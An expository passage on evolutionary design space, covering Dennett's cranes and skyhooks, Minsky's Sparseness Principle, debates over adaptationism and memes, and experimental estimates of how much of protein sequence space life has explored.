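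If no sequence produces a green-striped giraffe, the library does not hold every animal that people can describe. A defender could reply that an animal that no genome could produce is not a possible organism. The library would then hold all possible organisms by definition, but that claim would not help us work out which animals are possible. The reply would also fit poorly with Dennett's own definition, which allows surgery as a means of travel. If surgery counts, dye presumably does too, and someone could make a green-striped giraffe by dyeing one, although its calves would have the usual brown blotches.

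## Dennett's Design Space, cranes and skyhooks

The Library of Mendel holds sequences, and a sequence alone does not show whether an animal will be able to see or swim. Dennett compares reading genomes in isolation to judging novels by how often each letter appears in them. To find out how well designed an animal is, a biologist has to look at the whole animal in its environment. Dennett's Design Space is a larger space that also takes function into account. It contains everything that could be designed, by nature or by people. Its contents, according to *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* (Dennett, 2001), include whales, unicorns, spaceships, poems and mathematical proofs.

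In Dennett's Design Space, height represents how well a design works. If a letter of DNA changes and the animal works as before, its lineage has moved sideways, which Dennett calls drifting. If selection preserves a change that makes some part work better, the lineage has moved upwards, which he calls lifting. Without selection, lineages would sink, because most mutations that affect function are harmful.

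Height in Design Space stands for the amount of design in an organism, whereas height on Wright's landscape stands for fitness. A cave fish that loses its eyes may leave more offspring than its sighted ancestors, since eyes take energy to grow and are useless in the dark. It would then be higher on Wright's landscape, but few people would say it contains more design.

### Cranes and skyhooks

Natural selection does design work slowly, and many critics of Darwin have doubted that it could have done so much. Dennett distinguishes two possible sources of extra help, skyhooks and cranes. A skyhook is a mind-first power, an exception to the rule that all design ultimately comes from mindless processes. A crane also speeds up design work, but is itself a product of slower, ordinary evolution. Small cranes can help build larger ones, so a long series of them could lift a lineage a long way in Design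 Space without a miracle.

Sex is one crane. Suppose one beetle has a useful mutation in its first gene and another has one in its second. If beetles copied themselves, the two mutations could come together only if one of them happened again among the other beetle's descendants. If the two beetles mate, and each gene is equally likely to come from either parent, a quarter of their offspring have both mutations.

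But this cannot be why sex evolved. A sexual parent passes on only half its genes to each offspring, and selection cannot favour a disadvantageous trait for the sake of benefits many generations later. Some short-term advantage must have offset the disadvantage. Biologists still disagree about what it was, but in *Genes, Memes, & Minds*, his favourable 1995 review of Dennett's book, Maynard Smith thinks a plausible account is now possible. Maynard Smith's second example of a crane is the ability to learn.

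The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin explained in 1896 how learning could speed up evolution. In Dennett's version of the Baldwin effect, animals of a species are born with different brain wiring, and only one wiring produces a very useful behaviour. On a fitness landscape, this wiring stands like a telephone pole in a desert. An animal with one wrong connection does no better than an animal with ten, so selection cannot guide the species towards the good wiring.

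Suppose the animals can rewire themselves by trial and error, and keep the useful wiring if they find it. If that wiring takes twenty connections, each either on or off, there are about a million possible wirings. An animal born with ten connections fixed correctly and ten left open will need 1,024 random tries on average, and one born with eleven fixed correctly and nine left open will need 512. Each further correct connection halves the search, so animals born closer to the useful wiring tend to find it earlier in life and benefit for longer. Learning therefore turns the pole in the fitness landscape into the top of a slope, which a population can climb by selection, one connection at a time.

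Unlike Dawkins's weasel program, this process needs no stored target, because an animal only has to recognise a good result when it gets one. What an animal learns does not enter its genes, but selection favours genes that shorten the search. The effect weakens once learning takes only a few tries, because genetically fixing another connection then saves little time.

Dennett also accused the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould of looking for skyhooks, because Gould stressed historical accident and the limits that development imposes. Mitchell found this unconvincing, since a mindless process can include both. Dennett's own definition of a skyhook as a mind-first power supports her, because neither accidents nor constraints on how embryos grow are such powers.

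### One space for organisms and artifacts

Dennett's central claim is that organisms and human artifacts belong to a single Design Space. Dawkins treats a spider's web and a beaver's dam as parts of the animals' extended phenotypes, the effects of their genes beyond their bodies. Dennett applies the same idea to people and their books. Engineers and their tools belong to the tree of life, so everything they make has a history that runs back through it. He suggests that finding a clam-rake on an alien planet's beach would be more exciting than finding a clam, because the planet must first have produced something able to make a rake.

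Dennett adds that the two libraries contain each other, because the Library of Babel holds every genome in printed form and the Library of Mendel holds the genomes of the people who write books. But "contain" has a different meaning in the second case. Shakespeare's genome doesn't contain *Hamlet* the way Babel contains a printed genome, since a man with the same genome might never have written a line. The argument shows that books depend on genomes, but not that genomes determine which books people write.

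Dennett later used a thought experiment to examine who does the design work when one designed thing makes another. Dr Frankenstein builds a robot, Spakesheare, which writes a play called *Spamlet*. If Frankenstein stored the finished play in the robot's memory, he is the author. If the robot only corrected his spelling, it did a tiny part of the work. But if he gave it false memories and an urge to write, and it then tried out and rejected ideas until it had a play, most of the work happened inside the robot. Dennett regarded Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, as a real case of this kind, because none of its programmers could have won those games. Deep Blue also relied on earlier work by its designers, as Kasparov did on coaches, books and generations of other players.

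Dennett grants that the human part of Design Space differs from the rest, chiefly because people have foresight and can put up with a useless prototype for the sake of a later version. Designs also pass freely between unrelated people, whereas genes usually pass from parent to offspring. In one of the rare exceptions, a mite that feeds on fruit flies seems to have carried a piece of DNA from the egg of one fly species to the egg of another in the mid-twentieth century. The DNA then spread rapidly through the second species.

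Maynard Smith goes further than Dennett and doubts that anyone could tell an evolved organism from an artifact by examining it. As an aircraft engineer in 1945, he spent two days studying captured German weapons and asking what each part was for, and he later asked the same kind of question about the teeth of mammals. If astronauts met something on Mars with eyes and legs, he argues, they would have to find out where it came from, and even that might not settle the matter. A large collection might be more informative than a single specimen, because traits that pass only from parent to offspring sort organisms into groups within groups, as cats fall within mammals and mammals within vertebrates. Machines need not follow this pattern, since engineers can copy a good component into any machine that needs it.

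All designed things share a history through the tree of life, but placing them in a single space also requires a rule for what counts as a step. Dennett gives no such rule for measuring the distance from a bicycle to a beaver. In 2001 he acknowledged that the spatial metaphor comes so naturally that it may hide its limitations.

### When a resemblance needs a reason

Dennett argues that because Design Space is so large, the chance that two independent searches arrive at similar designs is "Vanishing unless there is a reason". He therefore takes a close resemblance to suggest either that one design was copied from the other (or both from a third), or that something favours this design over its rivals.

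He tests the rule by asking what intelligent aliens would have in common with us. They would probably have the same arithmetic, because only that arithmetic is correct. But it would be astonishing if they wrote it with the symbols 1, 2 and 3, since countless other shapes would work equally well. Suppose two civilisations each pick their ten digits at random from a thousand easily drawn shapes. The chance that they pick the same shape for every digit is about one in 10³⁰, so a match would be strong evidence of contact.

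| Feature | Would a match with aliens be surprising? | Dennett's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in energy and materials | No, its absence would be | Complex structures break down without them |
| Eyes in animals that move about | No | Where light is plentiful, vision gives cheap, detailed information about distant things |
| Binary code in computers | No | It has engineering advantages |
| Five digits on each limb | Yes, unless five has some unknown advantage | It looks like an accident of ancestry |
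| The numerals 1, 2, 3 | Extremely | No shape is better than many others |

Taking in energy is a forced move, a term from chess for the only legal move that avoids immediate disaster. Eyes are what Dennett calls a Good Trick. Plants do without them, but eyes are so useful to moving animals that many lineages have evolved them independently.

The five digits of the human hand may be like the QWERTY keyboard, an accident of history that became hard to change. Such an accident can create a local necessity. Once ancestral animals had settled on five digits, their descendants had ten fingers to count on, which made ten an obvious base for arithmetic (though the Maya used twenty). Dennett therefore thinks that when we ask whether a trait is accidental or necessary, the answer is usually "both". The laws of physics impose some necessities everywhere, while others hold only for lineages with a particular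 past.

The rule also explains why flaws and arbitrary details are the best evidence of copying. Two engineers may independently design the same ideal part, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Dennett had heard that the publishers of *Who's Who* insert a few invented people to catch competitors who copy their entries. Scholars of Plato used shared errors to work out which manuscripts descended from which. Some errors suggested that a scribe taking dictation had pronounced Greek differently from the person reading aloud. In biology, the small bones of a mammal's ear correspond to bones in a reptile's jaw. Hearing does not require bones with that origin, so the correspondence is evidence of common descent.

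Human achievements differ in the same way. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey asked which he would sacrifice if one had to disappear: Newton's *Principia*, *The Canterbury Tales*, *Don Giovanni* or the Eiffel Tower. He chose the *Principia*, because someone else would soon have discovered the same laws, but nobody except Mozart would have written *Don Giovanni*. Dennett replies that scientists would still miss the *Principia*, because Newton's methods were cranes that others could use on different problems.

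However, the "reason" in Dennett's rule can be that development produces a trait easily, not that the trait is useful. There is about a one in 85 chance that two biomorphs grown from random genotypes in Martin and colleagues' space will both be vertical lines or both be dots. They match because the drawing rule produces these shapes very often, although neither shape is useful and neither biomorph is a copy of the other. A biologist therefore has to rule out this explanation before concluding that a shared trait is a Good Trick.

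### Minsky's Sparseness Principle

Dennett's confidence about alien arithmetic rests partly on an argument by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) proposed that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, those things will tend to be identical. He called this the Sparseness Principle. So any mind that develops by trying out simple processes should come across certain ideas early, because nothing else that does a similar job is nearly as simple.

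Minsky's evidence came from a search through Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a fixed list of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand, starting with the smallest sets of rules. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most soon got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all lengthened a string of symbols by one, again and again, which is a simple form of counting. Minsky expected any machine that counted in a similar but different way to be far more complicated.

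The number of small machines is limited. A machine that uses two symbols and has n internal states needs 2n instructions. Each instruction specifies which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next (or whether to halt), so there are 4(n + 1) possibilities for each. This gives 8² = 64 machines with one state, 12⁴ = 20,736 with two, and nearly 17 million with three. As Minsky points out, there are too few small sets of rules for every pattern of behaviour to have its own. Most complicated patterns need a larger machine, so changing a simple machine's behaviour even slightly will usually require a much longer list of rules.

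Minsky thought arithmetic was rigid for the same reason. If someone leaves out the number 4 and makes 2 + 2 equal 5, then 5 has to become even, and so do 7 and 9. Once every sum works again, only the names of the numbers have changed. If someone instead declares that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 equals zero and 4 + 5 equals 3. Such systems have uses in mathematics, but they are no good for counting objects such as sheep.

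Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and thought they might apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution. The search supports a narrower claim than the one he drew from it. It covered only one way of writing programs, and another notation could change which processes are shortest. It also does not show that evolving brains try processes roughly in order of simplicity, and a mind could count without discovering the rest of arithmetic. Dennett argues more simply that arithmetic is correct and therefore useful to anyone who has to keep track of things, which is a better reason to expect it elsewhere.

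Minsky suspected that the concepts of object, cause and goal are as hard to replace as arithmetic. If so, aliens that make plans would need some way to represent goals. But two minds could share the concept of a goal and still want completely different things.

### How much design does a thing contain?

Lifting implies that some things contain more design than others. Dennett relies on intuition to judge that sharks contain more design than amoebas, and cars more than bicycles, but he admits that nobody has found a satisfactory way to measure design. Complexity is a poor measure because good design is sometimes simple. He admires the British Seagull outboard motor, for example, for having so few parts that could break.

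The amount of work that went into a design is also a poor measure of how much design it contains, since two people can reach the same solution with different amounts of effort. Dennett illustrates this with a puzzle about how far a bird flies between two trains. The trains start 100 miles apart and approach each other at 30 and 20 miles an hour, while the bird flies back and forth between them at 120 until they meet. A slow solver adds up the lengths of all the bird's flights, while a quick one notices that the trains meet after two hours, so the bird covers 240 miles. Measured by work, the slow solver's answer contains more design, although the two answers are identical. Dennett could measure design by quality instead, but he would then need a separate argument that better designs always take more work.

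Mitchell finds the same difficulty with "organized complexity", which Dawkins and Dennett say natural selection explains. Biologists have measured complexity by chromosome length and by the number of genes, cells or cell types, among other things. She points out that it is unclear which of these natural selection explains, or how long evolution should take to get from one level to the next.

Dennett replies that some of Darwin's critics need a measure as well. When they say selection has not had enough time to do all the work, he asks, "All what work?" If the work were only changing DNA letters, there would have been more than enough time. He also claimed, following Dawkins, that sequences change fastest when selection is absent. The evolutionary geneticist H. Allen Orr called this a mistake in a hostile 1996 review. Dennett (1996) conceded in *One Fan's Pratfalls* that he had been ambiguous.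 He said he had meant how fast a lineage leaves its starting point, not how soon it reaches a particular design.

Even on that reading, Orr has a point. In an asexual population of a million, a new mutation with no effect has a one-in-a-million chance of spreading to every member. A mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent has about a 2 per cent chance. If beneficial mutations were plentiful, selection would therefore change sequences much faster than drift. Selection usually slows change because harmful mutations are far more common than beneficial ones.

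Dennett eventually gives up any single scale of height. A lineage without eyes is not worse designed than one with eyes, because it may never have faced the problem that eyes solve. This concession is sensible, but it means that lifting can be judged only relative to a particular problem. One eye can be better than another at forming an image, but there may be no answer to whether a shark stands higher than an oak tree.

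### Adaptationism and culture

Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin had argued in 1979 that biologists were too quick to assume that every trait is an adaptation. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the curved triangles of masonry between the arches and the dome. They saw the spandrels as by-products of putting a dome on arches, even though the spandrels hold mosaics so well that they might seem designed for the purpose. Dennett answered that builders could have filled the gaps in other ways, and that these triangles were probably the best solution. He also cited the engineer Robert Mark, who had found that the spandrels help support the dome.

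The spandrels may therefore be a poor example, but that does not settle how many traits of living things are by-products. Maynard Smith, who had organised the symposium for which Gould and Lewontin wrote their paper, thought the paper had done good by forcing biologists to support their stories with evidence. He still sided with Dennett on the main point, since nobody can study feathers or eyes without asking what they are for. In *Darwinian Fundamentalism*, Gould (1997) answered Dennett's book by attacking what he saw as its pan-adaptationism, determinism and reductionism. Orr called adaptationism "an extremist style of evolutionary thinking", though he denied that his criticism undermined Darwinism. Their warning applies to forced moves. To call a trait forced, a biologist needs evidence that the alternatives fail, not just that the trait is common.

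Orr also challenged Dennett's extension of natural selection to culture. Dennett holds that selection can work on anything that copies itself with variations, whatever it is made of. In culture, the copies are memes, Dawkins's term for ideas, tunes or habits that spread from person to person. Orr replied that the material matters, because selection would fail if parents' traits blended in their offspring. If each child were the average of two randomly paired parents, the variation in a population would halve every generation, leaving less than a thousandth for selection to act on after ten generations.

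Dennett answered that blending is a fault in the rules of inheritance, not in the material. Gregor Mendel and Fisher worked out rules that avoid blending without knowing that genes are made of DNA. This answers Orr's wording well but leaves open whether ideas follow suitable rules. Two political opinions can blend in a way that two genes cannot. Orr also objected that we know very little about how people hold ideas, and Dennett pointed out that early geneticists were just as ignorant about how bodies hold genes. But those geneticists knew the pattern in which traits passed from parents to offspring, and Maynard Smith is uneasy about memes because nobody knows the corresponding pattern for ideas.

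The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treated the question as one of degree. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he described a space in which each point represents a whole population and how it evolves. One axis measures how reliably offspring resemble their parents, another measures how smoothly fitness varies among similar organisms, and a third measures how much reproductive success depends on an organism's own features rather than on things like its location. Populations that score high on all three can build up complex adaptations. Ideas that people garble whenever they repeat them would score low on the first axis, even if some were much more popular than others.

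Dennett adopted diagrams of this kind in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), with axes for how much the designers understand, how directed their search is and how much they rely on an overall plan. A termite mound is near one corner, because no termite has a plan of it. Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família church in Barcelona, which resembles some termite mounds, is near the opposite corner, because Gaudí worked from ideas about the whole building. Dennett argues that culture began near the termites, with habits that people copied without understanding them, and moved gradually towards deliberate design. He had treated foresight as the chief difference between engineers and evolution, but here it became a matter of degree. Picasso boasted that he did not search but simply found, which would put him at the corner farthest from the termites. Dennett had doubted this boast in 2001, after seeing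 dozens of Picasso's drawings on a single theme at an exhibition in Valencia.

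## How much of the space life has sampled

Dennett assumes that life has tried only a tiny part of what is possible, and that each lineage has searched close to where it already was. Proteins are good for testing both assumptions because biologists can count the possible sequences exactly and make proteins that no organism has ever made.

### Counting sequences

No laboratory could make more than a tiny fraction of the 20¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹³⁰) possible proteins of 100 amino acids. According to *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts*, a collection with the mass of the Earth would contain at most 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ different proteins.

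*How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life* (Dryden, Thomson and White, 2008) estimates an upper limit on the number of protein sequences life has tried. It assumes that there are 10³⁰ bacterial cells with 10⁴ genes each, and that every gene is unique and turns into a completely new one every year for four billion years. This gives 4 × 10⁴³ sequences. The assumptions are deliberately extravagant, since bacteria of the same species share many genes and most genes change slowly. Even so, the total is only about one in 3 × 10⁸⁶ of the possible sequences of 100 amino acids.

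For a lower limit, they assumed a billion bacterial species with a thousand genes each, and one changed gene per species per year. They report a result of 4 × 10²¹, but these assumptions yield only 4 × 10¹⁸. The higher figure would require all thousand genes to change every year. On any of these estimates, the share of sequences that life has sampled is Vanishing in Dennett's sense. The share is even smaller for longer proteins. *Percolation in protein sequence space* gives 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences for a medium-sized protein.

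### The case for a nearly complete search

Dryden and colleagues nevertheless concluded that life may have explored all of the sequence space that matters. They argue that 10¹³⁰ is misleading because sequences that do the same job are counted separately. For example, one family of bacterial enzymes uses a region about 150 amino acids long to recognise short stretches of DNA. Biologists know thousands of versions of this region, which have almost no sequence in common.

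If many amino acids are interchangeable, the effective alphabet is smaller than twenty. In the most extreme proposal, only two kinds matter, those that attract water and those that repel it, and only at the 33 or so positions on the protein's surface. Many working protein units are also only about 50 amino acids long. The number of distinct sequences then falls steeply:

| Kinds of amino acid | 33 positions | 50 positions | 100 positions |
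|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 × 10⁴² | 10⁶⁵ | 10¹³⁰ |
| 8 | 6 × 10²⁹ | 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 3 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10²³ | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 2 | 9 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁰ |

With 4 × 10⁴³ attempts, life could have covered many of these smaller spaces. But Dryden and colleagues slightly overstate the coverage. They list eight kinds at 50 positions and three kinds at 100 as fully explored, though these spaces are about 36 and 13,000 times as large as the paper's upper limit on attempts.

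A more serious problem is that the number of attempts does not measure how much of the space they covered. Evolution makes new proteins by altering old ones, so its attempts cluster around proteins that already exist. In a reduced alphabet, many attempts are also repeats, because replacing one water-repelling amino acid with another leaves the sequence unchanged. A search could therefore make far more attempts than there are sequences and still miss whole regions of the space.

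Two or three kinds of amino acid are also probably not enough for every job. Simplified proteins can fold and function, and the earliest life may have used only four or five amino acids. But in the DHFR experiment, nearly all the working variants had one of two amino acids at the middle position. A two-letter alphabet would group both with other water-attracting amino acids that did not work there.

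The more persuasive part of the argument is that an untried sequence may still produce a design that has already been tried, just as most untried combinations of human gene variants would still produce a human.

### Sequences, folds and functions

A protein's fold is the three-dimensional shape of its chain, and life appears to have sampled a much larger share of possible folds than of possible sequences. Wolf, Grishin and Koonin, in *Estimating the number of protein folds and families from complete genome data*, put the total number of folds at about 1,000 for compact, water-soluble proteins. *Estimating the total number of protein folds* (1999) estimated that there are about 4,000 possible folds and that about 2,000, or half, occur in nature.

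Both figures extrapolate from natural proteins, so they are a weak guide to folds very different from those that evolved. Cossio, Trovato and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Universe of Protein Structures beyond the Protein Data Bank*, instead used a physical simulation of a chain of 60 amino acids and collected about 30,000 compact shapes in which it could settle. These included all the known folds of similar length, which made up only a small part of the set. Life may therefore have used a large or small share of the possible folds, depending partly on whether every shape that is stable in a simulation counts, since a real protein also needs a sequence that reliably folds into that shape.

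Functions are harder to count than folds. A single fold can support many functions, and unrelated folds can support the same one. Life has certainly sampled only a minute fraction of the possible sequences, but nobody knows what fraction of the possible functions that sample includes, because nobody has a list of everything a protein could usefully do.

### How common working proteins are

Most protein sequences may be useless, as Dennett supposed most genomes are. *Evolutionary Innovations and the Organization of Protein Functions in Genotype Space* suggests that perhaps no more than one in 10,000 folds into a stable structure, which would still leave about 10¹²⁶ sequences of 100 amino acids. Finding out how many of those do something useful requires experiments, and two well-known ones produced very different estimates.

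In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched about six trillion proteins, each with a random stretch of 80 amino acids, for any that would bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They attached each protein to the RNA that encoded it so that they could copy the successful ones. They passed the proteins over a material coated with ATP, kept those that stuck, made more of them and repeated the process. Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, reports that after eight rounds 6.2 per cent of the proteins stuck. These belonged to four families, unrelated to each other or to any known protein. Further rounds of mutation and selection produced a protein that bound ATP tightly and bound similar molecules at least a thousand times more weakly.

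Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one random protein sequence in 10¹¹ would bind ATP. Brem cautions that the early ATP-binding proteins seem to have used their attached RNA to hold the ATP, so proteins that can bind ATP without RNA may be rarer.

Douglas Axe's estimate of 2004 was one in 10⁷⁷. Axe studied part of an enzyme that protects bacteria by breaking down penicillin and related antibiotics. The Panda's Thumb's *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (2007) explains how he reached his figure:

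1. He made a weakened version of the enzyme, with changes at 22 per cent of the 153 positions in the part he was studying. It worked at 25 °C but not at 37 °C.
2. He chose four clusters of ten positions and replaced the amino acids in each cluster at random, while roughly preserving the pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling positions.
3. He counted how many variants let bacteria grow on a low dose of antibiotic. In two clusters about one in 3,000 did, in another about one in 100,000, and in the last none did.
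4. From these results he calculated that, on average, about 38 per cent of the allowed replacements at a position leave the enzyme working. For 153 positions, that gives 0.38¹⁵³, or about one in 10⁶⁴.
5. He then allowed for the rarity of suitable water-attracting patterns and for other folds that might do the same job, which brought the estimate to one in 10⁷⁷.

The long multiplication makes the result very sensitive to small errors. If the average tolerance were 50 per cent instead of 38, step 4 would give one in 10⁴⁶, a difference of 18 orders of magnitude.

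Art Hunt objects on The Panda's Thumb that the weakened enzyme was bound to be unusually sensitive to further changes, so its low tolerance is a poor guide to normal enzymes. Axe chose it because the natural enzyme is so robust that it would hide the requirements for a barely working one. That aim is reasonable, but testing a protein already close to failure may lead to an underestimate of how many sequences can work, just as testing a very robust one may lead to an overestimate. Hunt also points out that other enzymes with unrelated structures break down the same antibiotics. Axe's final figure includes an allowance for other folds, but he estimated that allowance rather than measuring it. Ali (2025) quotes Hunt as later saying that, to his knowledge, Axe had never addressed the critique's central points.

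The two experiments measured different things. Keefe and Szostak counted sequences of any kind that could do an easy job, binding ATP in a test tube. Axe studied a harder job, carrying out a chemical reaction that keeps a bacterium alive, and extrapolated from variants of a single protein. Mutating a known protein can reveal only variations on one solution, whereas a pool of random sequences can reveal unexpected ones. Even experiments that mutate known proteins disagree. The Panda's Thumb cites estimates of one in 10⁶³ for a protein of 92 amino acids and one in 10²⁴ for a protein of 93.

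Advocates of intelligent design have used Axe's figure to argue that evolution could not have produced new proteins. Miller (2025), of the Biologic Institute, where Axe was working in 2007, revives the claim that working sequences are often exceedingly rare in *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins*. Miller fairly objects that random-sequence experiments find only simple activities. He also argues that mutations do more and more damage as they accumulate, so nearly all the sequences that work must lie within a limited distance of the natural one. This is hard to reconcile with the existence of unrelated enzymes that break down penicillin, or with the finding in Povolotskaya and Kondrashov's *Sequence space and the ongoing expansion of the protein universe* that proteins inherited from the last common ancestor of all life are still growing less alike.

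The claim that life's sample is small hardly depends on which estimate is right. If one in 10¹¹ sequences binds ATP, there are about 10⁹³ ATP-binding sequences of 80 amino acids. If only one in 10⁷⁷ sequences works, there are still about 10¹¹⁸ working sequences of 150 amino acids. Both numbers are far greater than 4 × 10⁴³.

The rate matters much more for whether a first example could arise by chance. A thousand litres of pond water contain about 10¹² bacteria. If each produced one new random protein, a function that occurs once in 10¹⁰ sequences would almost certainly turn up, but one that occurs once in 10⁷⁷ would not turn up even in 4 × 10⁴³ random attempts. Most new proteins evolve from old ones, though, so their evolution depends instead on Maynard Smith's condition on the neighbours of working proteins.

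### Alternatives to an ancient protein

New proteins descend from existing ones, so evolution's search is local. It is less obvious how much this restricts the outcome, which might be one inevitable solution or any of hundreds.

In *Alternate evolutionary histories in the sequence space of an ancient protein* (2017), Starr, Picton and Thornton examined a case where biologists know what evolved. Steroid receptors are proteins that respond to hormones such as oestrogen and testosterone by attaching to particular short stretches of DNA and switching genes on. More than 500 million years ago, the gene for an ancestral receptor was duplicated, and one copy evolved to recognise a new DNA target. Three amino-acid changes in the part that touches the DNA switched its preference. Eleven changes elsewhere had made the switch possible by making the protein bind DNA more strongly in general.

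Starr and colleagues started with a reconstruction of the ancestral protein, inferred from its living descendants, and added the eleven changes. They made all 160,000 (20⁴) combinations of amino acids at four positions, the three that had changed in history and one beside them. They identified the combinations that worked by using yeast cells that glowed when a protein bound the DNA.

Besides the historical solution, 828 combinations recognised the new target at least as well and ignored the old one, in chemically different ways. The historical route took three steps, but 64 other solutions could also be reached from the ancestor within three steps without passing through a non-working protein, some in only one or two. If binding to the new target had to improve at every step, several alternatives were more likely to evolve than the one that did.

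The starting point had much less effect on whether a protein could evolve the new function than on which sequences it could evolve. More than 90 per cent of the proteins that recognised the old target could switch to the new one in three steps or fewer, but most pairs of starting points led to entirely different sets of solutions. Without the eleven earlier changes, the number of combinations that recognised only the new target fell by a factor of 20, the shortest route from the ancestor grew to five steps, and over a quarter of the starting points had no route to the new target.

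*Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* describes a similar pattern in experiments that selected several related proteins for new functions. The functions evolved readily from both ancient and modern proteins, but the resulting sequences depended strongly on the starting protein. Dryden and colleagues had concluded that there is "no role for contingency" at the molecular level. These experiments contradict that conclusion for sequences, but they fit the weaker claim that evolution can often find a given function from many starting points.

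Four positions are a small part of a protein, and an experiment in yeast may miss differences that matter in an animal. The historical solution has survived in the receptor's living descendants, so it may have some unknown advantage. Starr and colleagues suggest instead that it survived because later mutations came to depend on it, making it hard to change. Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*, give such dependence a smaller role when selection does not favour the changes.

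### How predictions decay

If a mutation had the same effect in every protein of a family, a biologist could test it once and predict its fate over millions of years. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2022), in *Epistatic drift causes gradual decay of predictability in protein evolution*, measured how far this is true. They compared nine versions of the DNA-binding part of the steroid receptors, seven reconstructed ancestors and two living descendants, spanning 700 million years. In each version they tested all 19 possible amino acid replacements at all 76 positions, nearly 13,000 mutations in total.

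The effects of 60 per cent of the mutations differed significantly among the nine proteins, and 22 per cent changed direction, from helpful to harmful or the reverse. Most of the mutations whose effects stayed constant destroyed the protein every time. The effects that changed usually did so gradually. Each amino acid replacement during evolution altered the effects of about 60 other possible mutations, most of them slightly, and these alterations added up.

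Park and colleagues describe how long a mutation's effects stay predictable by its half-life, the amount of sequence change after which the correlation with its earlier effects falls by half. About a quarter of the mutations had short half-lives, and their effects in the ancestral steroid receptor barely predicted their effects in a modern human one. Another 20 per cent were partly predictable, and the remaining 54 per cent kept their original effects almost unchanged.

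The mutations a protein can tolerate therefore change as it evolves. Among mutations with short half-lives, 90 per cent of those the ancestor could have tolerated became too harmful in at least one descendant, and 55 per cent of those it could not have tolerated became acceptable later. A biologist who looked only at the changes that happened would miss most of the mutations that became too harmful.

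The decay may not be equally strong in other proteins. *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1* reports that, in the family of enzymes Axe studied, interactions between mutations have lasted long enough to leave traces in distant relatives. This is evidence against a landscape that changes completely after a few mutations, but compatible with the slow drift that Park and colleagues found for many of the mutations they studied.

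### The recurrent laryngeal nerve

Anatomy also preserves traces of old routes. The recurrent laryngeal nerves carry signals from the brain to the voice box. The left one runs down the neck into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart, and returns to the throat. In a giraffe, the detour is several metres long.

In fish, the corresponding nerve runs fairly directly from the brain to the gills, passing behind one of the arteries there. As the descendants of early fish evolved necks, the heart and its arteries moved down towards the chest, and the artery drew the nerve down with it. The loop lengthened in small steps, but moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have required a different arrangement in the embryo.

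In a few people, an artery on the right side develops abnormally and the right nerve goes straight to the voice box, usually without affecting the voice. Since a direct route can work, selection against direct nerves is unlikely to explain the detour. The detour has some use, because the nerve also sends branches to the windpipe and gullet, but an engineer could supply those separately. It has not stopped giraffes from evolving long necks, and we cannot tell from one nerve how common such leftovers are.

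### Proteins with no natural relatives

Engineers can design a protein from scratch, without a series of working ancestors. *A Strategy for Combinatorial Cavity Design in De Novo Proteins* describes three decades of work on libraries of such proteins. The designers specify which positions attract water and which repel it, and let the amino acids vary. Many of these proteins fold into stable bundles of helices. In the lab, some bound metals or small molecules, and some sped up chemical reactions. This supports Dryden and colleagues' view that a simple pattern can be enough to produce a fold, but it also shows that workable proteins exist outside the families that life has used.

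*Selection of a promiscuous minimalist cAMP phosphodiesterase* reports a small enzyme, picked from a library of designed proteins, that breaks down a molecule cells use for signalling. It also notes that, with few exceptions, natural enzymes still speed up reactions far more than designed ones. Part of the difference may be that natural enzymes have had a very long time to improve.

A protein without ancestors can even be useful inside a living cell. *Selection of a de novo gene that can promote survival* describes a search through about 100 million random genes, most of them very short, for any that would protect *E. coli* from a toxin. One gene that did so worked indirectly, by altering the cell's system for maintaining its proteins.

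Machine learning lets designers more quickly propose protein sequences far from any natural family. *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* presents it as a way to reach new folds, enzymes and molecular machines in parts of the space that evolution has not explored. Someone must still make each proposed protein to find out whether it folds and does its job.

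## Replaying the tape of life

Starr and colleagues could make and test every alternative to an ancient protein at four positions, but nobody can do that for whole animals. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Gould instead imagined rewinding the tape of life to some moment in the past, erasing everything that came afterwards, and letting it run again. He expected a very different living world each time. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again".

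Gould's main example was the Burgess Shale, a rock formation in British Columbia that preserves soft-bodied animals from the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. Only a few of its many kinds of animal left lasting descendants. One possible survivor was *Pikaia*, a small swimming creature that may be an ancestor of all vertebrates. Others, such as *Opabinia*, *Wiwaxia* and *Anomalocaris*, died out. If the survivors were better adapted, the same ones should survive in every replay. Gould thought the extinctions were more like a lottery among animals that were equally well adapted in different ways. With a different draw, there might have been no fish, mammals or people.

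### Two meanings of contingency

Gould never defined contingency exactly. The philosopher John Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, found two ideas in Gould's book. One is unpredictability, meaning that the same starting point in the same environment can lead to different outcomes. The other is causal dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on what came before. Beatty contrasts causal dependence with a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim and so keeps no trace of where it started. Like fish, whales have no legs, but their small pelvic bones are a trace of their four-legged ancestors.

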